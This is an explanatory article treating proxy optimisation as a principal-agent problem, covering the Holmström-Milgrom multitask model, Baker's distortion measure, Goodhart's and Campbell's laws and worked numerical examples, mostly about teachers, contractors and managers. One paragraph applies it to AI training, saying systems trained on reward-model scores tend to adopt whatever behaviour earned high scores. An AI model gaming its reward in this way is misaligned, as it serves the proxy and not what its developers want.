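# Proxy optimisation under imperfect feedback as a principal-agent problem

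## What is the principal-agent problem, and what makes feedback imperfect?

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose choices determine an outcome the principal cares about. A problem arises when their interests differ and the principal cannot observe what the agent does, a situation economists call moral hazard. Employers face this problem with their employees, clients with their lawyers, patients with their doctors and company boards with their chief executives.

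A principal who cannot observe an agent's actions cannot reward them directly, and often cannot reward the outcome either, because nobody can measure it well enough or soon enough. The principal usually rewards a proxy instead, which is an observable signal used in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. When the agent is a paid worker, economists call the proxy a performance measure. An agent who responds to the reward does more of whatever raises the proxy, and how far this also serves the true objective depends on the proxy. The theory was developed for workers and firms, and researchers now apply it to AI systems, which developers train on scores that stand in for what they want.

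### Paying teachers by test scores

Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, a long-disputed policy, illustrates each part of the principal-agent problem. The school authority is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The true objective is the pupil's education, which includes curiosity, clear writing and the ability to think, and the proxy is a score on a standardised exam. Incentive strength, b, is how much the teacher's pay rises with each additional unit of the proxy. A bonus of $50 per point of class average means b = 50, and a fixed salary means b = 0.

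*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' exam results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder at teaching and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to drop activities that exams don't measure, such as encouraging creative thinking, and drill the basic skills that exams do measure, so they preferred a fixed wage. Both sides assumed that teachers respond to money, but they disagreed about where the extra effort would go. Economists use the term "effort substitution" for the shift that opponents feared, and a model needs more than one task to explain it.

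Some teachers went beyond drilling their pupils and cheated. Holmström and Milgrom note that in 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography pupils the answers to questions on a state test to improve her own performance rating. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a much larger case in Atlanta, where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Both are cases of gaming, which means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the true objective. Holmström nonetheless thought the debate was more about subtler problems, such as teaching to the test, than about cheating.

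Economists judge a pay scheme against the first best, which is the result the principal would get by choosing the agent's actions directly, minus the cost of the agent's effort.

### Why not pay for the outcome?

An authority that could watch every lesson and recognise good teaching would not need to offer a bonus. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979), a founding paper of the field, points out that a principal who sees the agent's action can write a contract that penalises the wrong action. But watching every lesson costs too much, so pay has to depend on the results of the teacher's work, which luck also affects.

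Paying for the outcome itself works when both parties can observe the outcome and the agent is risk neutral, meaning that they care about their average pay and not its variability. The principal can then in effect rent the job to the agent. The agent pays a fixed sum and keeps the full value of what they produce, so they weigh each hour of work as the principal would, which achieves the first best. Harris and Raviv (1979) accordingly found that a principal gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral agent.

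Holmström's lecture adds two special cases in which even a risk-averse agent can deliver the first best. In the first, luck plays no part, so the outcome reveals the agent's action. In the second, luck can only add between zero and one unit to output, so any output below the first-best effort level proves that the agent put in too little effort, and the threat of a harsh enough penalty deters this.

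Teaching fits none of this. The outcome, an educated adult, appears years later and owes much to parents and other teachers, so nobody can write it into this year's contract. That is enough to cause trouble even if the agent is indifferent to risk. Holmström and Milgrom, who credit the point to the economist George Baker, note that a principal cannot give an agent the full value of something that neither of them observes well. Most teachers are also averse to risk, so they would want a good deal of extra pay to let their income depend on how a class turned out.

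Holmström (1979) calculates the welfare lost to hidden action in an example. A repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average, and the owner sees only the running time. Only the repairman is risk averse. If the owner could see the effort, the best contract would pay a flat wage for 1 unit of it. When effort is hidden, the best contract pays more for longer running times, which makes the repairman's pay depend partly on luck, and he still supplies only half a unit. The paper's measure of their combined welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

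### Which extra signals are worth including?

The main result of the same paper is that when the principal already observes the outcome, making pay depend on an extra signal, such as a supervisor's report, is worthwhile if and only if the signal carries information about what the agent did beyond what the outcome reveals.

Even a very unreliable signal can be worth including in the agent's pay if the principal gives it little weight. The benefit to incentives grows in proportion to that weight, while the cost of the added risk grows roughly with its square, so for a small enough weight the benefit exceeds the cost.

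A signal can be useful without measuring effort. Suppose the machine can also fail because of a component that the repairman does not look after. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more, for the same running time, when the fault was outside his control. For teachers, the scores of other classes on the same exam can be useful in the same way, because they help to show whether the exam was hard that year. Holmström's lecture also gives an example of a worthless signal, from insurance. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss reveals nothing about the precautions beyond the fact that a burglary happened. The insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay for the rest.

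The result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect, and it does not show how much the signal is worth, which may be very little. The model also assumes that the agent supplies only one kind of effort. Holmström concluded in the lecture that when an agent has several tasks, the principal may do best to attach no reward to an activity even if it can be measured perfectly.

### Noise and distortion

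A little notation separates the two ways in which feedback can be imperfect. Let a be the agent's effort on each activity: a₁ for teaching the subject, a₂ for drilling exam technique. Let f be what one unit of an activity adds to the true objective, and g what it adds to the proxy. Then

true objective = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

proxy = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + ε

pay = fixed wage + b × proxy

The term ε is noise, the variation in the proxy that the agent's actions do not cause, such as a pupil having a cold or a lucky choice of questions. Distortion is a mismatch between the relative sizes of the f's and those of the g's. If every g were exactly twice the matching f, the authority could halve b and agents would behave as they would if each g equalled its f.

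A teacher with only one activity and f₁ = g₁ = 1 faces noise without distortion. If the teacher supplies 5 units of effort each year, the proxy might be 3 one year and 7 the next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and b is $50, the teacher's pay varies with a standard deviation of $100 for reasons unrelated to the teaching. A risk-averse teacher wants compensation for that risk, which gives the authority a reason to keep b lower than it otherwise would. But the teacher can raise the expected score only by putting more effort into the activity, which is what the authority wants.

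Holmström's lecture contains a simple case of distortion without noise. Only the first activity has any value to the principal (f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0), yet both raise the proxy equally (g₁ = g₂ = 1). Suppose the first activity is real teaching, the second is drill, and effort costs the teacher ½a₁² + ½a₂². A teacher who earns b per point increases each activity until another unit would cost b, so a₁ = a₂ = b. At b = 1 the authority gets 1 unit of real teaching, but to keep the teacher it has to cover an effort cost of ½ + ½ = 1, so it gains nothing. In the first best, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0, at a cost of ½, which leaves a gain of ½. Cutting b to ½ halves the teaching but leaves a gain of ¼, because the authority pays for much less drill.

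More data reduces the noise but not the distortion. If the authority measures a teacher n times, with independent errors of variance σ², the noise in the average has variance σ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. The rest of the proxy, g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, does not depend on n. Suppose two teachers are scored on the distorted measure just described. Anna puts 3 units into teaching and 1 into drill, while Ben puts in 1 and 4. Anna contributes 3 to the true objective and Ben contributes 1, but their expected scores are 4 and 5. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 4, a single measurement wrongly ranks Ben above Anna about 57% of the time, and the average of a hundred measurements does so about 96% of the time.

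Averaging also fails to remove errors that many scores share. A hard exam lowers every mark in the class, and the authority can't detect this by marking more scripts from that class, though it may by comparing the class with others. That comparison would not remove Ben's advantage, because his drilling gives him an edge over the other classes too. To counter distortion, the authority needs a different measure or a weaker reward.

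### Kerr, Campbell and Goodhart

Three authors working outside contract theory described the trouble with proxies in the mid-1970s, and their phrases are better known than the mathematics.

In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr criticised the people who design rewards. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing. The reward is misdirected from the start, so nothing has to break down for the problem to arise. Holmström cites the article with approval but found that it said little about what to do instead.

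The psychologist Donald Campbell presented his version at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, and it appeared in print as Campbell (1976), *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell's law makes two claims. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. Campbell saw both effects in American policing. Where officials judged a police force by its clearance rate, the share of crimes it solved, some officers failed to record complaints they had not solved. Burglars could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, one researcher believed, some they had not committed. In Texarkana's schools, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' score gains taught the answers to items on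 the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators under ordinary teaching but lost this value once scores became the goal. He took his evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of those relationships had failed, often worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that this led him to remark, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recommends Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, as the best source for the line, which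 he meant as a joke and based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the most quoted version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Kerr describes badly chosen rewards, while Goodhart describes a good predictor that fails when someone uses it for control. Campbell shares Goodhart's concern and adds that this use also harms the activity being measured. Goodhart also noted that the principal can contribute to the problem, because authorities that have set a target like to report success and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

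In the notation above, Kerr's folly is choosing a proxy whose g's have little relation to the f's. The other two concern what happens when b rises. While b is zero, few teachers use drill, a₂ stays near zero, and scores track real teaching closely. A bonus raises a₂ and weakens this relationship. Under this model, Goodhart's wording also seems too sweeping. If the g's are proportional to the f's, an agent under pressure can raise the expected score only by doing more of what the principal values, so the proxy remains a fair guide.

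To train an AI system on a reward, developers have it produce an output, then use a program or a reward model (a second model trained on human judgements) to score that output. They then adjust the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers wanted, and after many rounds the system tends to behave in whatever ways earned high scores.

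## Why does rewarding a measurable task draw effort away from the others?

In the early models of moral hazard, which had only one kind of effort, the drawback of a stronger reward is that the agent bears more risk. These models did not easily explain why many employees earn a fixed wage even in jobs where good measures of output exist. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom proposed an answer using a model in which several activities compete for the agent's time and attention. Rewarding one activity then has a further drawback: it can draw effort away from the others, even if the measure contains no noise and the agent does not mind risk.

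### The model

As before, a₁ and a₂ are the agent's effort on two activities. For example, a₁ might be a teacher's effort on teaching basic skills, which the exam tests, and a₂ the effort on teaching higher-order thinking, which it does not. The model allows any number of activities, but two are enough to show how it works.

Effort produces a benefit for the principal, B(a₁, a₂), and has a cost to the agent, C(a₁, a₂), both measured in money. The cost includes tiredness and lost free time, minus any enjoyment of the work, so it can be negative for a moderate amount of effort.

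The principal cannot see a₁ or a₂, but may receive a signal of each, equal to the effort plus noise. Pay rises in a straight line with the signals:

pay = fixed wage + b₁ × (a₁ + ε₁) + b₂ × (a₂ + ε₂)

If an activity has no usable signal, its b is zero.

A risk-averse agent needs extra compensation for uncertain pay, called the risk premium. In this model it equals ½ × r × the variance of pay, where r measures the agent's risk aversion. The teacher in the earlier example earned $50 per point, and the standard deviation of pay was $100, so the variance was 10,000. If r is 0.01, the risk premium is ½ × 0.01 × 10,000 = $50. Doubling the bonus to $100 per point quadruples the premium to $200.

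The fixed wage only moves money between the two parties, so the best contract is the one that maximises their combined surplus. When the principal rewards only the first activity, at a rate b and with noise of variance σ², this is

surplus = B(a₁, a₂) − C(a₁, a₂) − ½rσ²b²

Many real pay schemes have thresholds instead of a constant rate, and Holmström's lecture describes how agents exploit them. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target may gain by delaying sales until the next month if they have already met the target or can see that they will miss it. Under linear pay, one more sale earns the same amount whenever it happens, so they gain nothing by delaying. Holmström and Milgrom had proved in 1987 that linear pay is the best scheme under certain conditions, in which the agent works continuously and can watch the results accumulate. The agent in that model chooses the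 same effort throughout, which is why their 1991 model can treat effort as a single choice. They thought the 1991 model suited pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Dynamic versions of the problem with several tasks are more recent. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) models an investor who pays an entrepreneur a bonus for success but cannot monitor what the entrepreneur works on.

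### How the agent divides effort

Write C₁ for the marginal cost of the first activity, which is the amount by which the agent's total cost rises with one more small unit of a₁. That extra unit also raises expected pay by b₁. If b₁ is greater than C₁, the agent gains by doing more, and if b₁ is smaller, the agent gains by doing less. An agent who does some of both activities therefore settles where

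b₁ = C₁ and b₂ = C₂

The agent chooses effort so that pay per unit equals marginal cost. Noise does not appear in this condition because effort does not change how much pay varies.

If the agent earns nothing for the second activity, the second condition becomes C₂ = 0. The agent may still put effort into it. A teacher who enjoys class discussions will hold them without a bonus, up to the point where one more would be a burden.

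A reward for the first activity affects the second through the agent's cost. Two activities are substitutes if more effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if more effort on one lowers it. Marking practice tests all evening is a substitute for planning a debate for the next morning, because it makes the planning harder. Marking basic grammar exercises complements helping the same pupils to write essays, because it gives the teacher a head start. C₁₂ is the change in the marginal cost of one activity when effort on the other rises by a unit, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements.

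The size of the shift follows from the condition C₂ = 0. Suppose the two activities are substitutes and a bonus leads the agent to do one more unit of a₁. This raises C₂ by C₁₂, so the last bit of unrewarded work is now a burden and the agent cuts back. Each unit of a₂ given up lowers C₂ by C₂₂, the rate at which the activity's marginal cost rises with its own level. The agent therefore cuts a₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ units, which brings C₂ back to zero. This ratio measures effort substitution. If it is ½, every two extra units of rewarded work displace one unit of unrewarded work.

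In this account, the agent shifts effort to the rewarded task only because both tasks draw on the same limited time and energy. The agent does not want to cheat, and the bonus does not make them enjoy the unrewarded work less.

### How strong should the reward be?

The principal has to weigh the extra measured work against the unmeasured work that it displaces. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefit to the principal from one more unit of each activity, which play the part of f₁ and f₂ in the earlier notation. If only the first activity has a signal, and the agent does some of both, Holmström and Milgrom find that the best incentive strength is

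b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

We can derive the formula by supposing that the principal raises b just enough to get one more unit of a₁. The principal gains B₁ from that unit but loses B₂ on each of the C₁₂/C₂₂ units of a₂ that it displaces, so the net benefit is the formula's numerator. The agent's cost rises by b, because the marginal cost of a₁ equals b and the marginal cost of a₂ is zero.

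Getting the extra unit also increases the agent's risk, because the principal has to raise b by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. The term C₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of a₁ rises as a₁ increases. The term C₁₂²/C₂₂ is subtracted because the agent can also adjust a₂, which makes the extra a₁ less costly. Raising b by this amount adds r·σ²·b·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) to the risk premium. At the best b, the net benefit equals the agent's extra cost plus the extra risk premium, and solving for b gives the formula.

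The denominator would be much the same in a model with a single activity. It lowers b when the agent is more risk averse, the proxy is noisier, or the agent responds less to pay. Without noise or risk aversion, the denominator is 1 and b equals the numerator.

The sign of C₁₂ determines whether the unmeasured activity is a reason to weaken or strengthen the reward. If the activities are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the principal should pay less for measured work than it is worth, to protect the unmeasured work. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the numerator exceeds B₁. The principal should then reward exam results more strongly because the exam omits higher-order thinking, since a teacher who works harder on basic skills also finds it easier to teach pupils to think. The objection that a test leaves something out is therefore an argument against a bonus only if the omitted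 work is a substitute for the tested work.

If the displaced work is valuable enough, the numerator becomes negative, and so does b, which means the agent is penalised for measured success. An agent can usually avoid such a penalty by performing badly on purpose, which takes no effort, so the principal does best to set b at zero. Holmström could therefore conclude that even a perfectly measured activity may deserve no reward.

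### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, not Holmström and Milgrom's own. Suppose

C = ½a₁² + ½a₂² + ½a₁a₂ − a₂

B = 2a₁ + a₂

A unit of measured work is worth 2 to the principal and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 1. The term ½a₁a₂ makes the activities substitutes, with C₁₂ = ½. The final term, −a₂, represents the agent's own motive for the unmeasured work and makes its first units pleasant. There is no noise, and the principal can pay only for a₁.

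If an agent does some of both activities, its efforts satisfy a₁ + ½a₂ = b and a₂ + ½a₁ = 1. Solving these equations for different values of b gives the effort levels below, and the surplus is B − C.

| Contract | Measured work, a₁ | Unmeasured work, a₂ | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Best reward, b = 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| Full value, b = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
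| First best | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

Under a fixed wage, the agent does only the work they like. A reward equal to the full value of measured work, b = 2, produces a lot of measured work but eliminates unmeasured work. The best reward is b = 1.5, as the formula predicts, because each unit of measured work is worth 2 but displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, which is worth 1 per unit. At this reward, the agent does as much measured work as in the first best. All of the remaining loss, half a unit of surplus, comes from the missing unmeasured work, and changing b cannot recover it.

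Reversing the sign of the term ½a₁a₂ makes the activities complements. The best reward is then 2.5, which exceeds the measured work's own value of 2, because each extra unit of measured work leads the agent to do half a unit more of the other activity. A reward of 2 would reduce the surplus from 7.5 to 7.33.

With substitutes again, suppose the proxy is noisy and r·σ² = 1. The best b falls to 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86. After a risk premium of 0.37, the surplus is about 1.52, barely more than the 1.5 that a fixed wage achieves without risk. If r·σ² rises above about 1.07, the fixed wage is better, and the best b jumps from about 0.83 to zero.

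The drop occurs because starting to reward an activity has a fixed cost, as Holmström and Milgrom point out. For an agent already busy with unmeasured work, even the first unit of measured work has a cost of ½ in this example. Any b below ½ therefore exposes the agent to risk without changing what they do, so the principal has to choose between a substantial reward and none. In *Multitask principal-agent problems*, Bond and Gomes (2009) found another kind of abrupt change in a model of a firm whose manager oversees several projects. The best incentive schemes in that model are generally fragile, meaning that a small change in circumstances can make the manager's effort collapse.

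### When a fixed wage is best

The formula applies when the agent still does some of both activities. Holmström and Milgrom also examine a more extreme case, in which any reward for measured work destroys the value of the job. Their example is a contractor who renovates a house. Delays are common and very disruptive, and a homeowner could easily offer a bonus for finishing on time. Yet home renovation contracts rarely include such a bonus, while commercial construction contracts often do.

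The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, a₁, which the homeowner can measure, and attributes such as courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, a₂, which nobody can measure. The model makes these assumptions:

- An hour costs the contractor the same on either activity, so C depends only on the total, a₁ + a₂.
- The contractor is willing to work some hours without a bonus. The cost C is lowest at a positive total, T, and rises beyond it.
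- Both activities are valuable, but a renovation with no unmeasured care is worth nothing, so B = 0 whenever a₂ = 0.

They show in Proposition 1 that, under these assumptions, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor is risk neutral. They prove this by comparing the possible values of b.

If b = 0, the contractor works T hours, because that total has the lowest cost. The contractor is indifferent to how the hours are split and is therefore willing to follow the homeowner's instructions. The homeowner asks for the most valuable split, which includes some unmeasured care. The surplus is the value of that split minus C(T), and the contractor bears no risk.

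If b is positive, however small, moving an hour from unmeasured care to finishing on time raises the contractor's pay and leaves the contractor's cost unchanged. The contractor therefore puts every hour into finishing on time, so a₂ = 0 and the job is worth nothing. C(T) is the lowest possible cost, so the surplus is at most −C(T), which is lower than under the fixed wage.

If b is negative, the contractor avoids the measured activity and sets a₁ = 0, which leaves at best T hours of unmeasured care. The homeowner could have asked for that same split under a fixed wage, without exposing the contractor to any risk. A negative b is therefore no better than a fixed wage, which completes the proof.

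Suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours a week and the homeowner asks for 15 hours on keeping to schedule and 25 on care. In this model, a bonus of one dollar for each day saved moves all 40 hours to the schedule. Real contractors would not react so sharply. The model assumes that the contractor finds an hour equally burdensome on either activity, so even the smallest reward for one makes it preferable for every hour. In the worked example, the activities were only partial substitutes, and a moderate bonus was better than none. Holmström and Milgrom note, for a closely related model of employees, that under a more general cost function the best commission need not be zero.

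The model can still explain why homes and offices have different contracts. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so their buyers can specify and monitor quality, which makes a bonus for speed less likely to harm it. Holmström and Milgrom mention a rival explanation unrelated to effort. Homeowners often change the design after work has begun, which would cancel any agreed completion date.

### Work that nobody pays for

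In models with one activity, economists usually assume that an agent without incentive pay does no work. The assumption is harmless there because the best contract does not depend on how much the agent would work without that pay. With several activities the assumption matters, because a bonus for one activity can displace work the agent would have done on the others without a bonus.

If the final term, −a₂, is removed from the cost in the worked example, the agent has no motive of their own to do unmeasured work and never does any, whatever the value of b. Since a lower reward would not preserve any unmeasured work, the principal should pay the full value of measured work, b = 2, which yields a surplus of 2. A fixed wage, which earned 1.5 before, now produces no work and no surplus. Noise would still be a reason for a weaker reward, as in any model with one activity, but effort substitution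 would no longer be one.

Proposition 1 also loses its practical meaning if the contractor would rather do nothing than work without a bonus. T is then zero, and a fixed wage produces no renovation. A bonus for speed produces hours of work but no care, so the renovation is still worth nothing. The fixed wage is still the better contract, but only because it wastes less effort, and the homeowner would do better not to hire the contractor at all.

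The contractor in the proposition only has to be willing to work T hours and spend them as the homeowner wishes, and need not care about quality for its own sake. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Bonus Culture*, assume a stronger motive in their main model. Their workers differ in work ethic, meaning how far they do the right thing beyond what their material interest requires, and only this ethic leads them to do the task that nobody can reward. Bénabou and Tirole describe this treatment of the unrewarded task as the standard one. Either way, the case for a fixed wage depends on how much good work the agent would do if no reward were tied to it, which the principal may not know.

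### When the principal can measure every task

If the principal can also measure the second activity without noise, the worked example is easy to solve without weak incentives. Paying 2 for each unit of the first activity and 1 for each unit of the second makes the agent's pay match the principal's benefit, so the agent chooses the first best, with a surplus of 2.67.

Noise in the second measure brings some of the problem back. Suppose the first measure is still perfect, but r times the variance of the second measure's noise equals 1. The best rates are then 1.75 for the first activity and 0.5 for the second. The principal lowers the reward for the work it measures perfectly to make the agent more willing to do the work it measures badly. As the second measure gets worse, the best rate for the first activity falls towards 1.5, its value when the second activity can't be measured at all. The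 best reward for one activity therefore depends on how well the principal can measure the others. Sometimes the reward for one task is higher than the principal would like, for example because the agent keeps all the benefits of that task. According to a Saylor Academy textbook, the principal should then raise the rewards for the other tasks if the tasks are substitutes.

An hour of either activity is equally burdensome to the contractor, so the two rates of pay must be equal if both activities are to continue. Holmström explains that the agent is then indifferent between them again and will choose the split that the principal prefers. A poor measure of quality still lowers both rates, because they must match. If quality can't be measured at all, both rates fall to zero and the contractor is back on a fixed wage.

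Rewarding success on two measures jointly can work better than paying a separate rate for each. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) study tasks that are substitutes for the agent but complements for the principal. The agent would prefer to concentrate on one task, while the principal needs success on both. They propose reserving large rewards for success on several tasks together. Success on one task then makes effort on the other more worthwhile, so the tasks become complements for the agent too. This usually requires a scheme in which better results do not always mean higher pay, which the linear model rules out.

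Making an agent the owner of an asset can substitute for measuring how well the agent looks after it. Holmström and Milgrom consider an agent who produces output for sale and also looks after an asset, such as a business's reputation, whose value is hard to measure. If the principal owns the asset, a strong reward for output encourages the agent to neglect it, and under the model's assumptions a fixed wage is best. An agent who owns the asset suffers from any neglect, so a strong reward for output is safe, and it is also needed to stop the agent from spending too much time on the asset. They see this pattern in fast food, where at the time a franchisee who ran a McDonald's or Burger King restaurant paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while the manager of a similar company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. However, an agent who owns the asset also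 bears the risk that it will lose value through bad luck.

In an extension of their model, Bénabou and Tirole show that employers may reward two tasks in the wrong proportions even when both are measured. Workers in the extension earn rewards for both tasks, and noise in the measures limits how strong those rewards can be, so the results do not depend on work ethic. When employers cannot tell who is most productive, they use bonuses to attract the best workers, who gain most from performance pay. In the main model, perfect competition for these workers always pushes bonuses above the level that is best for society, and effort shifts away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. A single employer with no competitors sets incentives too low. The extension also explains why firms make little use of deferred pay, which would reward long-term results. Each firm would like to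 use more of it, but would be at a disadvantage unless its rivals did the same.

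## When is a measure good enough to reward strongly?

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, each signal measures effort on one activity, and problems arise when an activity has a poor signal or none. Many real measures, such as sales, patents and exam scores, respond to many activities at once, in proportions that differ from what those activities are worth to the principal. In George Baker's 1992 model of this problem, the best incentive strength depends on how well the measure matches the true objective.

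### An agent who knows what will raise the measure

Baker assumes that the principal and agent cannot write a contract on the true objective, so pay depends on a measure instead. Baker also assumes that the agent, but not the principal, learns something about the circumstances before the agent chooses how hard to work. The agent is risk neutral, so the principal has no reason to weaken the reward to spare the agent risk.

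Let e be the agent's effort. One more unit of effort adds Vₑ to the true objective and Pₑ to the measure. These play the part of f and g in the earlier notation, except that they now vary with the circumstances. Suppose that effort costs the agent ½e², so the marginal cost is e. An agent who earns b per unit of the measure gains b × Pₑ from one more unit of effort, and therefore works until

e = b × Pₑ

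Vₑ does not appear in this condition. Even an agent who knows exactly how valuable the work is has no financial reason to act on that knowledge. The expected surplus is the value of the effort minus its cost, where E[ ] means the average over all the circumstances that might arise:

surplus = b × E[VₑPₑ] − ½b² × E[Pₑ²]

A small rise in b adds value at the rate E[VₑPₑ] and adds cost at the rate b × E[Pₑ²]. The best incentive strength, b*, makes the two equal:

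b* = E[VₑPₑ] / E[Pₑ²]

In a made-up example, a firm wants valuable inventions but pays a scientist for patents, and the scientist can tell which ideas will be easy to patent. In one of two equally likely states, a unit of effort adds 10 to the true objective (Vₑ) and 5 to the measure (Pₑ). In the other, it adds 5 and 10. VₑPₑ is 50 in both states, and the average of Pₑ² is (25 + 100)/2 = 62.5, so b* = 50/62.5 = 0.8.

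At this rate the scientist puts in 4 units of effort when the idea is valuable and 8 when it is merely easy to patent. The firm would prefer 10 and 5, so the scientist works too little on valuable ideas and too much on easy patents. The average surplus is 20, compared with 31.25 in the first best.

The measure in this example is right on average, because a unit of effort adds an average of 7.5 to both the measure and the true objective. The table compares it with two other measures that have the same average.

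| Pₑ when the idea is valuable | Pₑ when it is easy to patent | b* | Effort in each state | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 and 5 | 31.25 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 7.5 and 7.5 | 28.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8 | 4 and 8 | 20.00 |

The middle row also applies to a scientist who cannot tell the two states apart and works equally hard in both. The firm therefore gains about 3 from a scientist's private knowledge if the measure matches the true objective, but loses about 8 under the measure in the bottom row, because the scientist uses that knowledge to find the easy patents.

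A principal must offer a strong reward to benefit from what the agent knows, but a strong reward also makes a poor measure harmful. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) studies this tension for a manager who divides resources between activities. The best contract puts more weight on the well-measured activity, so the manager tends to put too many resources into it. Raising the reward for the badly measured activity would lead to more gaming, so the paper suggests choosing a different kind of manager instead. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026), which has a similar model, argues that a principal can gain from a manager who does not share her objective. A manager who cares more than the principal about the badly measured activity could offset the bias in the contract.

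### Why a measure can track value until someone rewards it

The numerator of Baker's formula, E[VₑPₑ], is large when actions that raise the measure a lot also raise the true objective a lot. It does not depend on whether the measure and the true objective themselves rise and fall together, which people usually check when they look for a good measure.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, credits Baker with clearing up this confusion and illustrates it with a division's accounting earnings and its firm's stock price. The business cycle affects both, so they may be highly correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the stock price also reflects long-run ones. A manager paid on earnings therefore has a reason to neglect the long run, even if earnings and the stock price have moved together closely in the past.

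Rewarding a measure can make it less informative. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, considers why measures that seem informative degrade. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, illustrate his point with a school system that gives pupils standardised tests but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. Paying teachers for the scores would encourage them to teach to the test, which would make the scores less informative.

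The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) describes tests as estimates based on part of a subject. These estimates stop working when teachers concentrate on the part that the exam will include instead of covering the whole subject. In the same way, a pollster can estimate how a country will vote from a sample of a thousand people, but not if a candidate finds out who they are and campaigns only to them.

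Suppose average learning varies between classes with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a class's score equals its average learning plus noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between learning and scores is then about 0.98. Now suppose a bonus leads teachers to drill their pupils, some much more than others. If the points added by drilling have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to learning, the correlation falls to about 0.70.

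If every teacher drilled equally, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the correlation would stay at 0.98, even though the drilling wasted time. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence in favour of a bonus, even when the data were collected after the bonus began. The authority needs to know what teachers did to raise the scores.

Even if a school sets b to zero and pays nothing for scores, its teachers may still have an incentive to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that administrators can take good scores as evidence that a teacher is talented, which may lead to a higher salary later, and that they may use scores to decide who teaches which class.

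### The angle between the measure and the true objective

Feltham and Xie published a related model in 1994, in which the agent divides effort between several activities. Baker used a model of this kind in 2002 to describe a measure by its distortion and its risk. With two activities, f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as arrows on a graph whose axes are the two activities. If the arrows point in the same direction, the measure values the activities in the right proportions. The angle between them, θ, indicates how distorted the measure is.

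The length of the arrow g, written |g|, is the square root of g₁² + g₂². The product f·g is f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, which also equals |f| × |g| × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows f and g. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose that effort costs the agent ½a₁² + ½a₂², or ½|a|² for short. More work on one activity then has no effect on the marginal cost of the other. The agent increases each activity until its marginal cost equals its reward:

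a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂

The agent's effort is therefore an arrow in the direction of g. Changing b makes the arrow longer or shorter but cannot turn it towards f. After subtracting the risk premium, the surplus is

surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rσ²b²

This is greatest when

b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, compares the surplus at b* with the first best. In the first best, the effort on each activity equals its value, so a = f and the surplus is ½|f|². Substituting b* into the surplus gives ½(f·g)² / (|g|² + rσ²). Dividing one by the other gives

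share of first-best surplus = cos²θ × 1 / (1 + rσ²/|g|²)

The first factor reflects the loss from distortion and the second reflects the loss from risk. Without noise, or with a risk-neutral agent, the second factor is 1 and the share is cos²θ. An angle of 10° leaves 97% of the first-best surplus, so a small mismatch does little harm. The share falls to 75% at 30°, 50% at 45°, 25% at 60° and zero at 90°, where the measure is useless.

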